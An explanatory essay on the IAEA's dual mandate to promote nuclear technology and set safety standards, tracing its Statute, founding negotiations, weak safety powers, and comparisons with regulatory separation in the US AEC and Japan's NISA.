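# The IAEA's dual mandate: promoting nuclear energy and setting safety norms

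## What does the IAEA do, and what power does it have over nuclear safety?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. It helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and publishes safety standards that many governments copy into their own rules. ABC 17 News reported in December 2025 that the Agency had 181 member states and about 2,500 staff. Critics have long objected to its dual mandate, the pairing of promotion (working to increase the use of nuclear technology) with safety (preventing accidents and protecting people and the environment from radiation). Whether promotion compromises safety depends partly on how much power the Agency has over safety, which is less than its press nickname, the "nuclear watchdog", suggests.

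### Organs and departments

The IAEA operates under its own treaty, the Statute, and has its own members and budget. A state can join without belonging to the United Nations. A separate agreement links the two organisations, and the IAEA reports to the UN General Assembly each year and to the Security Council when peace and security are at stake. *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026) places it formally outside the UN system. Some lawyers prefer to call it an autonomous body within that system, but the choice of label does not affect its safety powers.

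Under the IAEA's Statute, two bodies made up of member governments set policy. The General Conference, where every member has one vote, meets once a year and approves the budget. Its 70th session opened on 14 September 2026, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026). Between sessions, the Board of Governors makes most decisions. It has 35 member states and generally meets five times a year. The Board also approves the publication of safety standards, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors* page.

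The General Conference elects 22 of the Board's 35 members. The outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and then the most advanced state in any of eight world regions not represented among those ten. More than a third of the states on the body that approves safety standards are therefore there because of their nuclear capability. These states also have the longest experience of running and regulating reactors, so the rule brings in expertise as well as an interest in nuclear energy.

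The Board appoints the Director General for a four-year term, with the Conference's approval, and he works under the Board's authority. He and his staff may not take instructions from any government. Rafael Mariano Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has held the post since December 2019, and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) still gave him that title on 3 December 2026. The IAEA's *Organizational Chart* for the end of 2023 shows six departments under him. The Department of Nuclear Energy, which includes a division for nuclear power, handles promotion, and the Department of Nuclear Safety and Security handles safety. The other four deal with safeguards, technical cooperation, nuclear sciences and applications, and management.

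### Four kinds of work

Safety, nuclear security and safeguards are separate concerns, though outsiders often confuse them. A flood that disables a reactor's cooling pumps is a safety problem. The theft of uranium from the site is a problem of nuclear security, which means protecting material and facilities against theft, sabotage and attack. If the government itself secretly moves the uranium into a weapons programme, the Agency's safeguards inspectors are supposed to detect it.

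In *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?*, a conference talk for the Agency's sixtieth anniversary, Hibbs (2017) traced the legal basis for each kind of work the Agency does and found it much stronger for some kinds than for others.

| Work | Legal footing | What states must accept | Departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Articles II and III.A.1–4 of the Statute | Nothing; they ask for help if they want it | Nuclear Energy; Nuclear Sciences and Applications; Technical Cooperation |
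| Safety | Article III.A.6, and conventions that states may join | The standards, in operations that the Agency assists; the duties in any convention they join | Nuclear Safety and Security |
| Nuclear security | No mention in the Statute; a 1980 convention on physical protection | The duties in the convention, if they join it | Nuclear Safety and Security |
| Safeguards | Article III.A.5, and agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Accounting and inspections, as their agreements lay down | Safeguards |

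Safeguards are the only part of the IAEA's work in which it routinely sends inspectors whom states are legally required to admit. The IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. No comparable inspectorate exists for reactor safety. The Agency's promotional work covers much more than power stations. Its department for sciences and applications works on cancer treatment, food and the marine environment. Much of the help reaches countries through the technical cooperation programme, which provides equipment, training and expert advice. Hibbs calls that programme the main reason the great majority of members belong to the Agency.

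### What the safety standards contain

The IAEA's safety standards have three tiers, according to its *Safety standards* page. Safety Fundamentals state the objective and principles, Safety Requirements set out what operators and governments must do to meet them, and Safety Guides recommend ways to meet those requirements. The Agency has published more than 200 standards, according to *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

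The IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), a short text containing ten principles, sits at the top of the agency's safety standards. The first principle gives a facility's operator the prime responsibility for safety, which it cannot delegate. The second requires governments to maintain a regulator independent of the operator and free of undue pressure from interested parties. Others require that a facility's benefits outweigh its risks and that protection be as strong as can reasonably be achieved.

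The safety objective in the IAEA's principles is to protect people and the environment "without unduly limiting the operation of facilities". That wording looks awkward for an agency that also promotes nuclear energy, but it is weak evidence on its own that promotion is written into the safety rules. Radiation protection everywhere weighs harm against cost and benefit, and eight other organisations, including the World Health Organization (WHO), co-sponsored the principles.

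The 23 listed contributors include 17 people from national authorities (most of them safety regulators), five Agency staff and one private consultant. Later drafts of any standard go to committees to which every member state may nominate people, then to a Commission on Safety Standards, and finally to the Board. Tonhauser (2009) put the Commission at 28 members, whom the Agency selects for technical competence. National regulators therefore have a lot of influence over the wording, though they come from countries that may have nuclear industries.

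### Whom the standards bind

Article III.A.6 of the Statute authorises the Agency to establish standards "for protection of health and minimization of danger to life and property". The article makes them binding on the Agency's own operations and on a state's operations that use the Agency's materials, services, equipment, facilities or information. It also lets a state ask the Agency to apply them to any of the state's other nuclear activities. Otherwise, governments decide whether to adopt the standards, according to the IAEA's page on emergency preparedness.

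The Agency's own operations are small, mainly laboratories in Vienna, nearby Seibersdorf and Monaco. A regulator on its staff oversees their use of radiation. The Agency invited an outside team to examine that arrangement, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*.

The Agency has strong powers on paper over the projects it assists. A state that receives technical or reactor assistance must first sign an undertaking to apply the standards to the assisted operation, according to an undated IAEA article. The Board must consider whether the proposed health and safety standards are adequate before it approves a project. Article XII of the Statute lets the Agency examine the design of a reactor, require safety measures and send inspectors. If the state does not correct a breach within a reasonable time, the Agency can suspend its help and take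 back what it supplied. The Board must also report the breach to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

In practice these powers have mattered much less than the drafters expected. Hibbs recounts that in the 1950s people assumed the Agency would inspect installations for safety much as it inspects them for safeguards. No treaty obliged states to accept such inspections, and the Agency gave up the aim during the 1970s. Meanwhile companies had begun to sell power reactors, and the Agency settled into a supporting role of planning, training and advice. If a country buys its reactor from a foreign vendor, sending officials to Agency courses in Vienna does not make the reactor an Agency project under the Statute.

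The Agency cannot license an ordinary power reactor, fine its operator or order it to shut down. Those powers belong to the national regulator. The Agency's safety reviewers come when a government invites them, and the government decides whether to carry out their recommendations.

The secretariat, meaning the Director General and his staff, has tried to change this. It sought binding standards as early as the 1960s, but the Board has never agreed. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, it proposed that states formally commit to hosting safety reviews. According to Hibbs, powerful states defeated the proposal. He reports two arguments for resisting: a binding global minimum would be hard to raise later, and an international regulator might blur the rule that the state with jurisdiction is responsible for the plant. Both have some force, but they also suit governments that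 don't want foreigners inspecting their reactors. This history counts against one simple version of the claim that promoting nuclear energy holds back safety, because the Agency's staff sought more authority over safety and member states refused it.

### Conventions and other routes to influence

Binding international law on nuclear safety exists in treaties that states choose to join. The IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety* (2022) lists four. Governments adopted two of them in 1986, after the Chernobyl accident. One requires a state to notify others of an accident that may send radioactive material across a border, and the other provides for emergency assistance. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994 and covers civil nuclear power plants on land. A 1997 convention covers spent fuel and radioactive waste.

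The Convention on Nuclear Safety works by peer review. Every three years, each party submits a report on how it has met its obligations, the other parties submit written questions and comments, and all parties then meet to discuss the reports. The Agency serves as secretariat to these meetings, but the convention gives it no power to make rules or verify the reports' contents.

Voluntary texts can still become law in other ways. The Agency first published regulations for transporting radioactive material in 1961, and they now form the basis of the rules of the International Maritime Organization and the International Civil Aviation Organization. National regulators also draw on the Agency's standards; the British regulator has used them as a benchmark for reviewing its own safety assessment principles. Hibbs adds that governments whose companies sell reactors urge first-time buyers to host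 Agency reviews, and that a country that declines may leave its own public wondering what there is to hide.

Most of the Agency's influence over safety therefore rests on its reputation. Governments follow its advice, and worried neighbouring countries accept its findings, to the extent that they believe its experts are competent and honest. A biased judgement could do damage without the Agency giving an order, so the accuracy of its statements about radiation and health deserves as much scrutiny as its formal powers.

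### Who else judges radiation harm

Three other bodies also work on radiation and health. The WHO, the UN's specialised agency for health, assesses radiation as one danger to public health among many. The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) reviews the evidence on radiation levels and their effects, and has no mandate to promote nuclear energy. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, recommends principles and dose limits. The IAEA takes UNSCEAR's findings and the ICRP's recommendations into account when it writes its standards. Agreement among these bodies therefore comes partly from relying on the same work, and is not always independent confirmation.

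### Dose, collective dose and delay

Disputes over nuclear accidents are usually about how much radiation people received and how many of them will fall ill. The sievert (Sv) is the unit for the dose to a person, weighted for the harm that different kinds of radiation do to different organs. It is a large unit, so most figures are in millisieverts (mSv), or thousandths of a sievert. People receive a few millisieverts a year from natural sources such as radon gas and cosmic rays.

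Collective dose is the average dose multiplied by the number of people exposed. If 10,000 people each receive 10 mSv (0.01 Sv), the collective dose is 100 person-sieverts. To estimate deaths from this, analysts commonly use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at the lowest doses. A common round figure is a 5 per cent chance of fatal cancer per sievert, so 100 person-sieverts would mean about five deaths.

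Nobody could detect those five deaths by counting, so the estimate depends entirely on the model. Where cancer causes one death in five, about 2,000 of the 10,000 people would die of it anyway, and chance alone would commonly move that total by about 40 in either direction.

The estimate also depends on which doses the analyst counts. If one million people receive 0.1 mSv each, the total is the same 100 person-sieverts, and the model again gives five deaths. An analyst who leaves out doses below 1 mSv would report none. Both results are arithmetically correct. The ICRP advises against predicting deaths by adding up tiny doses over huge populations because the risk at such doses is so uncertain. Critics of official estimates reply that leaving people out amounts to assuming that they come to no harm.

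The Agency's standards assume that there is no threshold dose below which radiation carries no risk, and the *Fundamental Safety Principles* acknowledge that rule-makers have to make such assumptions about low doses. This is the cautious choice, but the Agency deserves only modest credit for it because the assumption is standard across radiation protection.

Latency, the delay between exposure and disease, further complicates the count. Leukaemia can appear within two or three years, and thyroid cancer in exposed children within about five. Most other solid tumours take ten years or more, and the added risk can last for decades. Finding no increase in lung or breast cancer five years after an accident is therefore little evidence that the accident won't cause them.

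## Why was one agency told both to spread nuclear technology and to make it safe?

Governments negotiated the IAEA's founding treaty between 1954 and 1956, and their main worry was nuclear weapons. They agreed that countries without nuclear technology would get help with it and, in return, would let inspectors check that none of the help was used to make bombs. They hardly discussed reactor accidents. They gave the Agency a safety role largely because they expected it to store, ship and supply nuclear fuel on a large scale. Because it never did, most of its compulsory safety powers went unused.

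### Eisenhower's fuel bank

The plan goes back to the *Atoms for Peace Speech*, which US President Eisenhower gave to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. According to the IAEA, he had first meant to talk about nuclear fears, but in the end he also praised the uses of nuclear technology in farming, medicine and power generation.

Eisenhower's central idea was a bank for nuclear material. In the transcript kept by the Nuclear Museum, he asks the governments "principally involved" to begin making joint contributions of uranium and fissionable material (here, enriched uranium or plutonium, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb) to an international agency. The agency would guard the deposits and allot them to peaceful projects. Spreading the technology was meant to aid disarmament, because neither superpower could use the material sent to power stations in its warheads.

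The bank never came into being. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* puts the American pledge at 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the Soviet one at 50 kg and the British one at 20 kg. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960. Fischer helped negotiate the Statute and then worked at the Agency until the early 1980s, and the Agency published his book in 1997. He knew the events at first hand, but he sympathizes with the Agency, which matters most where he explains why governments refused the secretariat's requests.

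American officials knew that any country that learned to run reactors through Atoms for Peace would be closer to making plutonium for weapons. In 1956 John Hall, who ran international activities at the US Atomic Energy Commission, considered whether the United States should give up the program altogether. He concluded that it should not, because other suppliers would step in and would care less about where the material ended up. Officials called this dilemma "promotion versus control", and by control they meant control of weapons. Critics of the dual mandate now focus on a different conflict, between promotion and safety.

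### What the governments wanted

The United States wanted strong inspection rights, modelled on the agreements it was already signing with individual countries. It also wanted to win friends before the Soviet Union did. By the end of 1959, the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries.

The Soviet Union initially dismissed the proposal. It wanted nuclear weapons banned first, and its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that the scheme would spread stockpiles of weapons material around the world. The American diplomat Gerard Smith later recalled having to explain to the US Secretary of State that Molotov was the better informed of the two. The United States said it would go ahead regardless, and in July 1955 the Soviet Union joined the talks. It pressed for a small budget, limited responsibilities for the Agency and a close link to the Security Council,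 where it had a veto.

India wanted the technology without permanent supervision. Its chief negotiator, the physicist Homi Bhabha, saw nuclear energy as a shortcut to the prosperity of the industrial countries. India opposed safeguards on natural uranium, which it planned to use in its own reactor. It also opposed the rule that safeguards should follow nuclear material through each later generation of fuel, because a country that accepted help even once would never be free of inspectors. Bhabha complained that another clause, on surplus plutonium, would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna" dominate the states that took assistance. India won a phrase that limited safeguards to what was relevant to each project.

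Most developing countries came late to the drafting. Eight states, all of them Western allies or uranium producers, wrote the first draft. The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India then joined them for a second, finished in April 1956. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, record the complaints of those left out. Burma's delegate regretted in 1954 that nobody had asked Asia or Latin America to help organise the agency, and Indonesia's delegate warned against repeating the industrial revolution's division between haves and have-nots. These countries wanted seats on the Board, more power for the General Conference and a promise of help.

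They got part of this at the final conference, which opened in New York in September 1956 with 82 states present. An amendment from Indonesia and Pakistan, passed by 76 votes to none, gave the General Conference the right to discuss anything within the Statute's scope. The Statute also requires the Agency to bear in mind "the special needs of the under-developed areas of the world". The conference approved the Statute on 23 October, and it took effect in July 1957. Fischer writes that the only major disagreements at the conference were over who should represent China and over safeguards, which several developing countries likened to neo-colonialism.

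The nuclear powers therefore agreed to spread a technology they feared in exchange for inspections that the recipients resented. Because each commitment depended on the other, one agency was given both promotion and inspection. The exchange, which later shaped the Agency's budget too, did not include safety.

### Reading Articles II and III

Article II of the Statute gives the Agency two objectives and does not contain the word "safety". The Agency "shall seek to accelerate and enlarge" what atomic energy contributes to the world's peace, health and prosperity, and it must ensure, so far as it is able, that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose. Bechhoefer and Stein, who both worked with the American negotiating team, wrote that the new agency combined a positive and a negative function. Their negative function was the bar on military use.

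The Statute makes expanding nuclear energy the Agency's aim, while safety standards appear in Article III, sixth in a list of seven things the Agency "is authorized" to do. An IAEA official who argues for more nuclear energy is therefore pursuing the organisation's stated aim, and critics who want that to stop need to change the treaty or persuade the Board to read it narrowly. The Statute also has no general rule that safety comes first when it conflicts with expansion. It sets safety conditions for projects the Agency assists, but those are a small part of the nuclear industry.

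This does not mean that safety is legally inferior to the Agency's other work. Training scientists and exchanging information are in the same list of things the Agency is "authorized" to do, and nobody reads the numbering as a ranking. Article II also defines the aim in terms of atomic energy's contribution to health and prosperity, not the number of reactors. A power station that contaminates the surrounding farmland contributes to neither, so safety is arguably implied in the aim. Most importantly, the order of the articles does not show how the staff judge accidents.

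The founders may have cared more about safety than Article II suggests. The IAEA's *Ten Years Old*, a 1967 anniversary article, says that "the control of hazards and the development of power" were mainly in mind in 1957. But an organisation's own recollection a decade later is weak evidence, and "hazards" could cover bombs as well as accidents.

### Why safety was in the Statute at all

The practical reason was the fuel bank, since an agency that held tonnes of uranium would need rules for storing and moving it. If it also supplied reactors, it would want them to run safely. The negotiators therefore modelled the safety system on safeguards, with compulsory standards and inspections for projects that the Agency assisted. In 1957 the commission preparing for the Agency's opening suggested combining safety and safeguards inspections for convenience. The designers expected most international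 nuclear trade to pass through the Agency, and Fischer points out that the standards would then have bound much of the industrial world as well as the developing countries.

The agency's dual role followed an American model. Fischer calls the agency in the early drafts a kind of international reincarnation of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both developed and regulated nuclear power. Giving one body both tasks would have seemed normal to officials who worked with that commission.

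Other organisations were working on radiation safety before the IAEA existed. Rentetzi (2022), in *The Global Experiment*, traces the first international safety standards for industrial X-rays and radioactive substances to experts invited by the International Labour Organization in 1949, and the WHO began planning its own radiation programme in 1953. She argues that the IAEA's creation changed the whole system, because the new agency became the only one in the UN with a statutory responsibility to draft radiation standards for the full range of uses. However, its Statute requires it to consult the other organisations, and its 1959 agreement with the WHO covered how the two would work together.

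One safety task, studying the effects of radiation, went to a separate body, UNSCEAR, which the UN Secretary-General set up in March 1956 while the twelve states were still drafting the IAEA's statute. Public alarm about fallout from bomb tests had prompted the idea, and Western governments regarded military fallout as outside the IAEA's remit. UNSCEAR later became the UN's scientific authority on radiation from civilian sources too. Its separation from the agency that promotes nuclear energy has proved useful, but the founders did not separate the two to avoid a conflict of interest.

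### How compulsory safety became advice

The safety rules were meant to be applied through a supply system that never developed. Many members of the US Congress preferred to send nuclear material directly to chosen partners, so that none of it reached countries they distrusted, and buyers found it simpler to deal with manufacturers. The Agency arranged the formal supply of a power reactor only for Mexico and Yugoslavia, and Fischer describes its part in both cases as purely pro forma.

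Without the projects, there was little to inspect. In March 1960 the Board approved health and safety measures that allowed the Agency to inspect the safety of an assisted operation at most twice a year. The Agency carried out a few inspections in the early 1960s but never formally appointed a safety inspector. Around the same time the Board separated safety checks from safeguards inspections, which ended the plan to use the same inspectors for both. In 1976 it replaced routine safety inspections with advisory missions that needed the state's agreement, giving up a power the Statute had granted the Agency.

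The Agency's technical work still grew. An accident in October 1958 at a research reactor in Vinča, Yugoslavia, exposed six researchers to massive doses of radiation and killed one of them. In 1960 the Agency helped reconstruct the accident to find out how large the doses had been. In 1962 it issued basic standards for radiation protection.

The Agency made a more important choice in 1974, when utilities were ordering 25 to 35 reactors a year, many of them a country's first. It decided to write a common set of codes and guides for siting, designing and running reactors, rather than form a standing team of experts to examine each project that governments submitted. Some Western European experts resisted even the codes, and some people suspected that they were a disguised attempt to impose American standards on French and German industry. The Board decided that the codes would be recommendations,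 and it reaffirmed that decision when it reopened the question in the 1980s.

### What the accidents changed

In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The IAEA's Director General, Sigvard Eklund, proposed more safety staff, a larger safety budget, and binding treaties on accident notification and emergency assistance. The Board welcomed a bigger programme, as long as voluntary contributions paid for that year's expansion, but was more guarded about permanent posts. France, West Germany, Canada and Britain stressed that national authorities were ultimately responsible for safety. The Board turned down both treaties, saying clear guidelines would be enough.

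The guidelines failed seven years later. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the rest of the world did not learn of it for two days. Experts drafted the same two treaties that July and August, and the General Conference approved them in September. Hibbs attributes the difference to the scale of the disaster, which left the Soviet Union without the political leverage to resist. Governments blocked major changes more successfully after the less traumatic accidents in the United States and Japan.

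Chernobyl also made countries more open to the Agency's advice. In 1983 the Agency had begun sending teams to review how power plants were run, and most of the early teams went to developing countries. In 1986 four of the six requests for a review came from industrial countries, and by the end of 1995 the teams had visited 69 plants in 28 countries. Safety's share of the technical cooperation programme rose from about 8 per cent just after Three Mile Island to more than a quarter.

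The secretariat had wanted a general treaty on reactor safety since the 1960s. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994, after the German environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, took up the idea at a conference in 1991. Besides taking part in peer reviews, a party must examine its existing plants, make any urgent improvements needed, and close, as soon as practically possible, any plant it cannot improve. But the drafters refused to write the Agency's codes into the text because they feared freezing standards that would need to change, and each government still judges its own plants.

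The last known attempt was the failed proposal for committed safety reviews after Fukushima. Hibbs does not say which states defeated it or how, so this episode is weaker evidence than the refusals of 1974 and 1979, which Fischer documents in more detail.

### Who kept the powers weak

Member states refused to give the Agency stronger safety powers, so the promotional aim in Article II is a poor explanation for why those powers are weak. The secretariat even used promotion to argue for stronger rules, saying that a safety treaty would build public confidence and encourage international trade in nuclear power.

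Commercial interests did play a part, but much of their influence came through national governments. The four governments that insisted on national responsibility in 1979 all had nuclear industries to protect. When the Agency tried to set up a worldwide system for reporting incidents at power plants, it met objections that the information was confidential or proprietary, and Fischer notes that such reports could have embarrassed manufacturers and operators. Those interests would remain if the IAEA stopped promoting nuclear energy, and an agency devoted only to safety would have had to ask the same governments for the same powers.

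The secretariat's record also has flaws. In 1970 a symposium that the Agency held with the US Atomic Energy Commission concluded that the radiation dose from nuclear plants was "trivial" compared with natural radiation. Fischer thinks this may have been correct at the time but calls it complacent. The secretariat could want more power over safety and still be too optimistic about the risks. The history of the Agency's legal powers cannot show whether its scientific judgements tend to be too optimistic.

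Many governments accepted weapons inspectors, so sovereignty alone does not explain the refusals. Article III lets a state ask for safeguards on any of its nuclear activities. Some delegates in 1956 thought this clause naive because they believed no sensible government would request inspections of itself. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both superpowers wanted. The paragraph on safety standards gives governments the same option, but no worldwide treaty has ever required them to use it.

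## When does joining promotion and safety become a conflict of interest?

A conflict of interest exists when someone whose duty is to judge a matter also stands to gain from a particular answer. It comes with the position, so an honest person can have one, and it can exist before anyone has judged badly. The IAEA judges radiation risks, and under its Statute it must also spread the technology that creates some of them. The two tasks are compatible in much of its work, since a reactor meltdown is bad for the nuclear industry too. They conflict when the evidence is uncertain and a frightening answer would reduce public support for nuclear power, especially if outsiders can't easily check the work. These conditions apply much more to an estimate of future deaths from an accident than to advice on cooling pumps.

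### Why countries separated the two tasks

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promotion and safety. An early history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now oversees American reactors, quotes the instruction to "encourage widespread participation in the development and utilization of atomic energy". The Act also required the AEC to protect the public from radiation. According to the NRC's *History* page, the AEC tried to do this without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back the industry.

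A later NRC history describes how this went wrong. By the late 1960s, companies were ordering reactors so large that the AEC's experts no longer trusted the containment building to hold if a core melted. Safety then depended on the emergency core cooling system, which floods an overheating core with water, but engineers had little experimental evidence that it worked. The AEC planned a test reactor in Idaho but diverted money from it and other safety research to the fast breeder, a new type of reactor that AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg called "a priority national goal". The AEC's regulatory staff and safety advisers complained.

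In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary experiments on an electrically heated model core that was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one. About 90 per cent of the emergency cooling water escaped through the same break as the original coolant and never reached the core. The result was worrying but far from conclusive, because the model differed from a power reactor in many ways.

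The AEC tried to keep the tests out of public view and withheld information about them even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It decided to publish interim cooling rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem, and announced them in June 1971. Electricity companies were pressing for faster licences, and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to back the breeder. The NRC's historians conclude that the AEC acted hastily to protect public confidence and avoid licensing delays. They also record that the regulatory staff took the test results seriously and sincerely believed that existing designs were sound.

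The regulators also received only a small share of the AEC's budget for developing and regulating civilian reactors: $9 million of $239 million in 1969, and $54 million of $386 million in 1974. A Senate committee called them "weak and undernourished". By then the AEC itself had asked for a legal separation. President Ford signed the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* on 11 October, and the two successor agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). In the act, the U.S. Congress declared that separating licensing from the AEC's other functions was in the public interest. The act also gave the new regulator, the NRC, its own research office so that it would depend less on the promoters for evidence.

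Japan kept the two tasks together for much longer. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident, Japan's parliament set up an inquiry. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) called the regulators' independence "a mockery". NISA had told power companies that they need not plan for a station blackout, a total loss of power at a plant, because it was so unlikely. It then asked the companies to write the report explaining why. The inquiry had to use its legal powers to get evidence of this. In March 2011, the tsunami left three of the six reactor units at Fukushima Daiichi with no power at all.

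Besides blaming the ministry, the inquiry traced "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, partly to NISA's lack of expertise. The plant's owner also fought new rules because it feared they would interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. The Nuclear Safety Commission also went along with this, even though it was outside the ministry. The inquiry warned that renaming institutions would solve nothing. Japan's experience is therefore good evidence that a regulator should not be part of a ministry that promotes the industry, but weaker evidence that moving NISA elsewhere would have prevented the accident.

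By then separation was an international rule. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each party to ensure "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The IAEA (2024) counted 95 parties that April. The IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2010), known as GSR Part 1 and since revised, similarly requires governments to make the regulator effectively independent and to separate its functions from bodies whose interests could unduly influence it. The Agency's visiting reviewers check this, and an IAEA (2024) review of the United Kingdom has a section on the regulator's independence. The rule can be read loosely, though. Japan had already joined the convention when it created NISA inside the ministry in 2001.

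So the Agency asks governments to separate two tasks that it combines itself. A 2012 opinion piece in Common Dreams claimed that the regulatory capture found in Japan extended "right up to" the IAEA. *The IAEA Cannot Both Police Proliferation and Promote Nuclear Power*, a 2024 CounterPunch article by the anti-nuclear campaigner Linda Pentz Gunter, argues its case mostly with examples about weapons and the wartime danger to Ukraine's reactors. Those examples say little about safety norms, and capture in Japan doesn't prove capture at the IAEA. But a conflict of interest doesn't require collusion. Two technically advanced countries found that combining the tasks distorted their officials' judgement, and nobody has explained why international officials should be immune.

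### Does the rule apply to the Agency?

Joining promotion and safety does not create a legal conflict of interest for the IAEA. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires states to separate the work of their nuclear regulators from the promotion of nuclear energy, but it does not bind the Agency. The Agency also licenses no power reactors, so it can't approve a dangerous one to help the industry.

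Hibbs doubts that promotion and safety are fundamentally in conflict. He says the IAEA faces the same challenge as any country with nuclear power, which is to keep promotion separate from regulation and standard-setting. He recalls a four-day IAEA seminar in 2006 for about two dozen countries newly interested in nuclear power. Before it, the head of an East African delegation told Hibbs that his country aimed to have a plant in ten years. Afterwards, the delegate said it would need thirty. The anecdote shows the Agency's advice making a government less enthusiastic, but it is a single case, and telling a country that a plant will take longer is easier than reporting a higher death toll.

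The Agency has also separated the two tasks internally. In June 1994, the IAEA still had a single Department of Nuclear Energy and Safety, and it sent the department's head to the meeting where governments adopted the convention that contains Article 8. Later in the 1990s, it split the department in two. Safety now has its own Deputy Director General, who does not report to the head of nuclear energy.

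The AEC had tried a similar arrangement. In 1961 it moved its regulatory staff from the general manager to a Director of Regulation, who reported directly to the commissioners, and in 1963 it moved them to a different location. The trouble over the cooling tests came seven years later. The same commissioners still divided the money and decided what to publish. At the IAEA, both departments answer to one Director General, so separating them can stop a promoter from editing a safety engineer's report but can't determine what the Director General does with an awkward one.

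The comparison is limited because the AEC built reactors and nuclear weapons, with far more money at stake, and because national regulators have a large say in the IAEA's safety standards. The AEC's history shows that internal separation can fail, but not that it has failed at the IAEA.

The Agency accepts the principle of independent regulation for its own laboratories. According to World Nuclear News, the outside team that reviewed its in-house regulator in 2024 advised the Agency to consider formalising the regulator's independence and to check that the regulator had enough people and money. Nobody has set up a comparable safeguard for the Agency's public statements about accidents, even though those statements affect many more people.

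Because the IAEA has no licensing power, its judgments are also subject to fewer formal challenges than a regulator's. Critics of the US Atomic Energy Commission's cooling rules, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, raised enough doubt that the commission held public hearings, and licensing decisions can be contested in court. There is no equivalent procedure for an IAEA statement about the health effects of an accident, so bias in the agency's advice may go unchallenged for longer than bias in a regulator's decisions.

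Legal separation doesn't remove political pressure either. The U.S. Congress has amended the 1974 act many times, and by July 2024 the act required the NRC's head of reactor regulation to support "efficient, timely, and predictable" reviews. That requirement is reasonable, but it comes from legislators who want more reactors.

### How judgement can lean without bad faith

Promotion could affect the Agency's findings without anyone there lying. Fischer writes that the Agency's fortunes are "uniquely geared" to a single technology, unlike those of other UN agencies. But major accidents also enlarged its role. Its staff therefore have institutional reasons both to play accidents down and to take them seriously, and only the Agency's record can show which reasons have been stronger.

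A conflict of interest can influence which questions a regulator asks about safety. In the late 1960s the AEC refused to regulate the waste heat that power stations put into rivers because, it said, its legal authority covered only radiation. The courts agreed. According to the NRC's historians, the AEC also feared that the cost of cooling equipment would put nuclear power at a disadvantage against coal. A correct answer to a narrow question can still leave out the harm that people are worried about. For example, investigators might count cancers after an accident only among the most heavily exposed people.

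The choice of experts also matters, because the people who know most about reactors have usually worked for the industry, its laboratories or its regulators. A panel picked purely on experience may therefore share assumptions about which risks are acceptable. Excluding insiders would be a poor remedy, since some have raised safety concerns themselves. The AEC's own advisory committee was the first to warn about melting cores, and scientists at the AEC's laboratories shared some of the critics' doubts about the cooling rules. Regulators also need enough expertise to challenge companies, and NISA had too little.

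Funders can influence results without asking for particular findings, because they decide which studies take place. When the AEC moved money from safety tests to breeder reactor development, it delayed evidence that might have embarrassed it, whether or not anyone intended the delay.

Finally, officials choose how to announce a finding. In the earlier example of five predicted deaths that nobody could detect among 10,000 people, they could truthfully say either "We found no increase in cancer" or "our study could not have found the increase we expect", but a newspaper would write a very different story from each. Most people read only the summary or the press release, so a slant there can matter more than one in the technical chapters.

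Small biases in an estimate compound. If four separate, defensible choices each lower an estimate of deaths by a fifth, the final figure is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent, of what it would have been. A reviewer who checked the choices one at a time would find nothing scandalous.

### Three tests

Comparing the Agency's statements with later evidence is more useful than trying to judge its motives, which are hard to observe. The tests in each case are whether the Agency's errors tend to understate risk, how fast it corrects them, and whether bodies that don't promote nuclear energy reach the same finding.

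If promotion biased the IAEA's safety assessments, their errors would tend to understate the harm from radiation rather than fall in both directions. A few cases can't prove much, however. An assessor equally likely to err either way would make three errors in a row toward reassurance one time in eight, and the IAEA's cases aren't independent, because some of the same experts and models recur. A lopsided record also wouldn't show that promotion was the cause, since governments that want a calm public could produce the same pattern in an agency with no promotional task. Disagreements over the model used to predict disease don't count as errors where nobody can detect the disease.

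The time the Agency takes to correct an overly reassuring statement should be measured from when good contrary evidence became available to it. This may be long after the accident, since most cancers take years to appear. A long delay after that point suggests reluctance, but it may also reflect ordinary bureaucracy, so the best comparison is with how quickly the Agency withdraws statements that turned out to be too alarming. A prompt correction shows that its staff are willing to change their minds, but it can't undo decisions people made based on the original statement.

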